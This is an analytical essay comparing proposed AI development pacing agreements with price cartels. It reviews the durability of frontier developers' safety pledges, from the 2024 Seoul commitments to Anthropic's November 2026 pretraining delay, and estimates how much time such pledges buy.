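A cartel punishes a cheat with a price war, which costs the other members some profit. The most obvious way to punish a developer that breaks a pacing agreement is to resume the race, which exposes every other member to the danger they were trying to avoid. If the race raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, a company worth 800 billion dollars loses an expected 80 billion by punishing somebody else, so a cheat may reasonably doubt that its rivals will do it. Developers could cut their prices or withhold computing power instead, but these penalties might look small to a company that expects a permanent lead. Returning to the agreement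 afterwards also wouldn't undo the progress made during the race.

Some people doubt that the leaders would hold back. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join such an arrangement and that technology executives seem competitive by nature. OPEC is backed by governments, but governments have rivalries too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China.

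*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down, and that nothing could make them stop. But by September, ABC News reports, Amodei thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles. A missile cap works because a few extra missiles don't help a country build better ones. The comparison is weaker if a small lead in AI can grow.

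*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that states gain by racing. It argues that they overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If governments accepted this argument, their position would be closer to the 10 per cent rows of the earlier table than to the 1 per cent rows.

Environmental treaties suggest starting with something easier. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but threats to impose the strongest ones may not be credible, so the paper recommends splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements. Amodei's plan similarly starts with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as building biological weapons, then moves to shared testing and finally a speed limit. The easier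 agreements would let governments practise inspection but wouldn't slow AI development.

These differences matter more for some cartel findings than for others. Growth by outsiders and disputes over terms should threaten a pacing agreement at least as much as they threatened cartels, because neither problem depends on what the agreement restrains. Cartel collapse rates are harder to transfer because they come from agreements that made money for their members. They probably understate the risk of collapse for an agreement that costs its members money, unless those members fear the dangers of AI enough to offset the loss.

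### How long would restraint need to last?

A pacing agreement could collapse as easily as a price cartel and still last long enough to serve its purpose, because developers might only want time for a specific piece of safety work. Members of a price cartel would want to collude indefinitely.

The table shows the chance that an agreement lasts as long as needed at two yearly risks of collapse. The lower risk, 4.9 per cent, is the rate of natural death among convicted international cartels. The higher risk, about 12 per cent, is derived from legal American export cartels, 52 per cent of which survived five years. Both columns assume that the risk stays constant from year to year.

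| Restraint needed | Risk of 4.9 per cent a year | Risk of about 12 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 95 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 30 months | 88 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 69 months | 75 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 10 years | 61 per cent | 27 per cent |

The 30 and 69 months are the two common rules in Gan's model. The shorter one has a much better chance of lasting, but it achieves only about 40 per cent of the longer one's reduction in risk. (The lower rate of collapse is probably flattering, because it covers only convicted cartels.)

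The value of a short delay depends on what developers learn from it. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. If safety research achieved nothing, a delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models. A short agreement therefore makes most sense when developers know which problem they need time to solve.

Developers outside an agreement also limit how long it can last, because a complete pause without Chinese developers could use up the American lead within about a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led jointly by the United States and China, to last until development can continue without catastrophic risk. That would bring the largest group of outsiders into the agreement, but an agreement with no end date has to survive much longer than one meant to gain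 a year.

A fixed end date gives each member a reason to defect before the others, as a known end to growth does in a cartel, but only if members comply purely for fear of later punishment, as in the 1 per cent rows of the earlier table. In the 10 per cent rows, a developer still does better by holding back on the last day if it is confident that its rival will too, so a short agreement can last until its end date.

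Progress on safety could also weaken the agreement before it ends. If the research that the agreement allowed time for lowered *p* from 10 to 5 per cent, the developer in the first example would now gain by defecting, even though a 5 per cent chance of disaster would still be far more than the rest of the world should accept.

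## How have AI developers' pledges of restraint held up so far?

AI developers were promising restraint well before they talked about pacing, so there is a short record to compare with that of the cartels. Some promises are joint agreements, in which several companies accept the same terms, and others are policies that one company writes for itself. A joint agreement ends as a cartel does, when its members stop keeping it, but a company can rewrite its own policy at any time without breaking a promise to a rival.

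### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

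Each company also had to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep a risk below its threshold. Nothing else in the record that the leading developers have signed together comes as close to a pacing agreement. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, much as if each member of a cartel could pick its own minimum price.

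Companies have only partly kept even their promise to publish safety frameworks. METR, an independent evaluator, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, when 20 companies had signed the commitments. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of the model's safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping them.

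Lapses like these might have started a price war in a cartel, but they didn't hurt the other signers, since a rival's late document doesn't take anyone's customers. The commitments have therefore never been tested by the kind of breach that breaks up cartels, in which one member visibly gains at the others' expense.

### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

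Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the danger. In return, it promised to press the American government for regulation. The frightened developer in the last section reasons the same way when it races because its rivals are racing anyway.

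Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. Its February 2025 framework says that whether the company adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Under such clauses, one developer's weak safeguards could lead all the others to weaken theirs, even if that developer never signed anything. For example, if safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, three developers might be at 8 when an outsider releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could then drop to just above 3 if it judged that this added little to the overall risk.

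These clauses resemble a cartel's threat to match a price cut, but they lack its deterrent effect, because a developer that skimps on safeguards may not mind if OpenAI does the same. They do make it less risky for a company to adopt strict rules, because it won't have to keep following them if its competitors don't. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders know when it happened.

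### A promise that ended

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer making a pledge and later dropping it. In September 2023, it promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026. In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Kaplan said it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy describes delaying development if Anthropic both leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

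The promise had lasted 29 months. In a study of cartels, this would count as a natural death caused by competition from firms outside the agreement. But Anthropic had no partners in the promise, so the case is better evidence of how long a company will hold itself back alone than of how long rivals will hold back together.

Anthropic had also made a smaller change in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its stricter security standard. It narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by some kinds of insider. The change may have been reasonable, but it meant that the release did not really test whether Anthropic would keep to the original standard.

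Google DeepMind expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation. Since 2025, developers' frameworks have come to cover more dangers, but the promises that would require a company to stop have become more conditional.

### September's endorsements

By the summer of 2026, developers were openly saying that none of them could slow down alone. Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. The employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures, but it is a request to the American government and doesn't commit the companies to anything.

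Some temporary slowdowns followed, including OpenAI's pause in August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, so it was unclear what the companies were doing with the time.

Amodei's September essay describes three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, embedded evaluators. The second step, which includes limits on the rate of progress, requires the whole industry.

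The other leaders' endorsements were short. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis endorsed only the general direction and said the details needed working through. None of these replies named a limit, a date or a way to check compliance, so they contain no specific commitment that a company could break.

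David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected instead that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

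### The pledge that two rivals kept

One exchange did produce a matching pledge. Altman called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Both companies acted within about two months. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

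Amodei calls this a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This process involves no punishment, and a company can go first without a promise from its rivals.

The mechanism seems to suit practices whose burden is small compared with the goodwill they earn. Giving an evaluator a desk and a laptop doesn't slow a company's research. A company that trained a weaker model than its rivals might impress some recruits, but it would also lose customers. The episode is therefore encouraging evidence that developers would accept inspection, which a pacing agreement would need, but much weaker evidence about whether they would accept the limits inspectors would check.

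### An accord and a call

The White House preferred to leave AI companies in charge. At the signing of its accord on 29 September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

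The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. According to Mascellino, the company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone. The signers were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Musk and OpenAI's president, Brockman. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

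The regular meetings may eventually matter more than the controls, because they give rivals a place to settle disputes. Cartels often depended on such meetings, though these rivals have no limits to argue about yet.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

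Google and Meta had signed a joint pledge in Washington six weeks earlier, so they don't object to all such pledges. But one of the three leading developers did not sign the Call, and no Chinese company is known to have signed either document. These absences would have been a serious weakness if either document had contained real limits.

### The announcements of 30 November

The first pledges to include numbers came at the end of November. In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would slow it. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A fifth principle would govern the pace of frontier development as a whole.

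Anthropic announced three measures of its own. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also adopt a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models' capabilities (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

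Anthropic's delay has a start, a length and a purpose, but it doesn't depend on what any rival does and doesn't commit Anthropic to delay again. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic postponed training because it wanted better safeguards, nine months after dropping its promise to stop training when its safeguards fell short. A company's policy is therefore an imperfect guide to its behavior, which may be more or less restrained than the policy requires.

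Hours later, OpenAI announced a different kind of commitment, saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to the same. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

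Until there is an agreed level for the first limit, no rival can show that OpenAI has broken this commitment. The commitment may still lead to a more definite one. Four days later, Kaplan's reply about perplexity included an offer to work with OpenAI on better measures. A cartel's first problem is agreeing on terms, and this public discussion between two rivals was about as far as developers had got in solving it.

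### How much time do the pledges buy?

Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up almost half the lead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different figure by asking about danger instead of competition. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Researchers can presumably improve their methods in the meantime, so the later run produces a better model and makes up most of the lost time.

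A pledge can be a real sacrifice for a company and still do little for safety. Anthropic could lose customers during a six-week delay if a competitor releases a better model first, yet the delay might hardly change when anyone builds a dangerous model.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
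| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The paper proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an auditor check the figures, and move most of the computing power used for capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In its example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent.

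*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study the waiting period separately. It finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that these delays fall short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

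These figures all rest on one group's view of how AI progress works, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The group also favours much stronger action. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate with China. Still, the ranking in the table is probably more reliable than the individual numbers, because postponing one training run lets the research continue, a waiting period temporarily takes away the researchers' best tool, and a cap on computing power limits the research directly.

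### Too young to measure

| Pledge | Made by | Began | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training if safeguards fall short | Anthropic alone | September 2023 | Dropped after 29 months |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | May 2024 | 30 months old, with some frameworks late or missing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | September 2026 | Both have begun |
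| White House accord | Six companies | 29 September 2026 | 67 days old |
| Paris Call | Ten companies, six countries | 9 November 2026 | 26 days old |
| Delay of pretraining | Anthropic alone | November 2026 | Runs until at least January |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | 30 November 2026 | Five days old |

The newer pledges are too recent for their survival to be a sign of strength. A pledge with an even chance of collapsing within a year, which is far worse than the cartels managed, would still have an 88 per cent chance of lasting 67 days and a 95 per cent chance of lasting 26.

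The Seoul commitments have lasted long enough for the same calculation to be informative. They would have had a 17 per cent chance of surviving this long if their yearly chance of collapse were 50 per cent, and an 88 per cent chance if it were 4.9 per cent, the rate of natural death among convicted cartels. Their survival therefore favours the lower rate by about five to one, if the commitments restrain their signers enough for the comparison with cartels to be fair.

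The pledges that have survived probably don't show that AI developers would keep an agreement they had more to gain by breaking. In the general incentive constraint, a firm that earns 50 by keeping an agreement, 51 by breaking it and 40 after its collapse needs a discount factor of only 0.09 to keep it. If breaking it would bring in 100, the firm needs 0.83. Almost any company would keep the first agreement, so its survival is weak evidence that the second would last. The same doubt applies to the longer-lived American export cartels, because many of them may not have been fixing prices.

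Anthropic's two newest measures will soon provide better evidence. In January, the company will either resume pretraining on the earliest date it gave or wait until it has met the higher standard it described. The 14-day wait will first matter when Anthropic finishes a model good enough to speed up the company's research, and METR's staff will be inside the company at that point.
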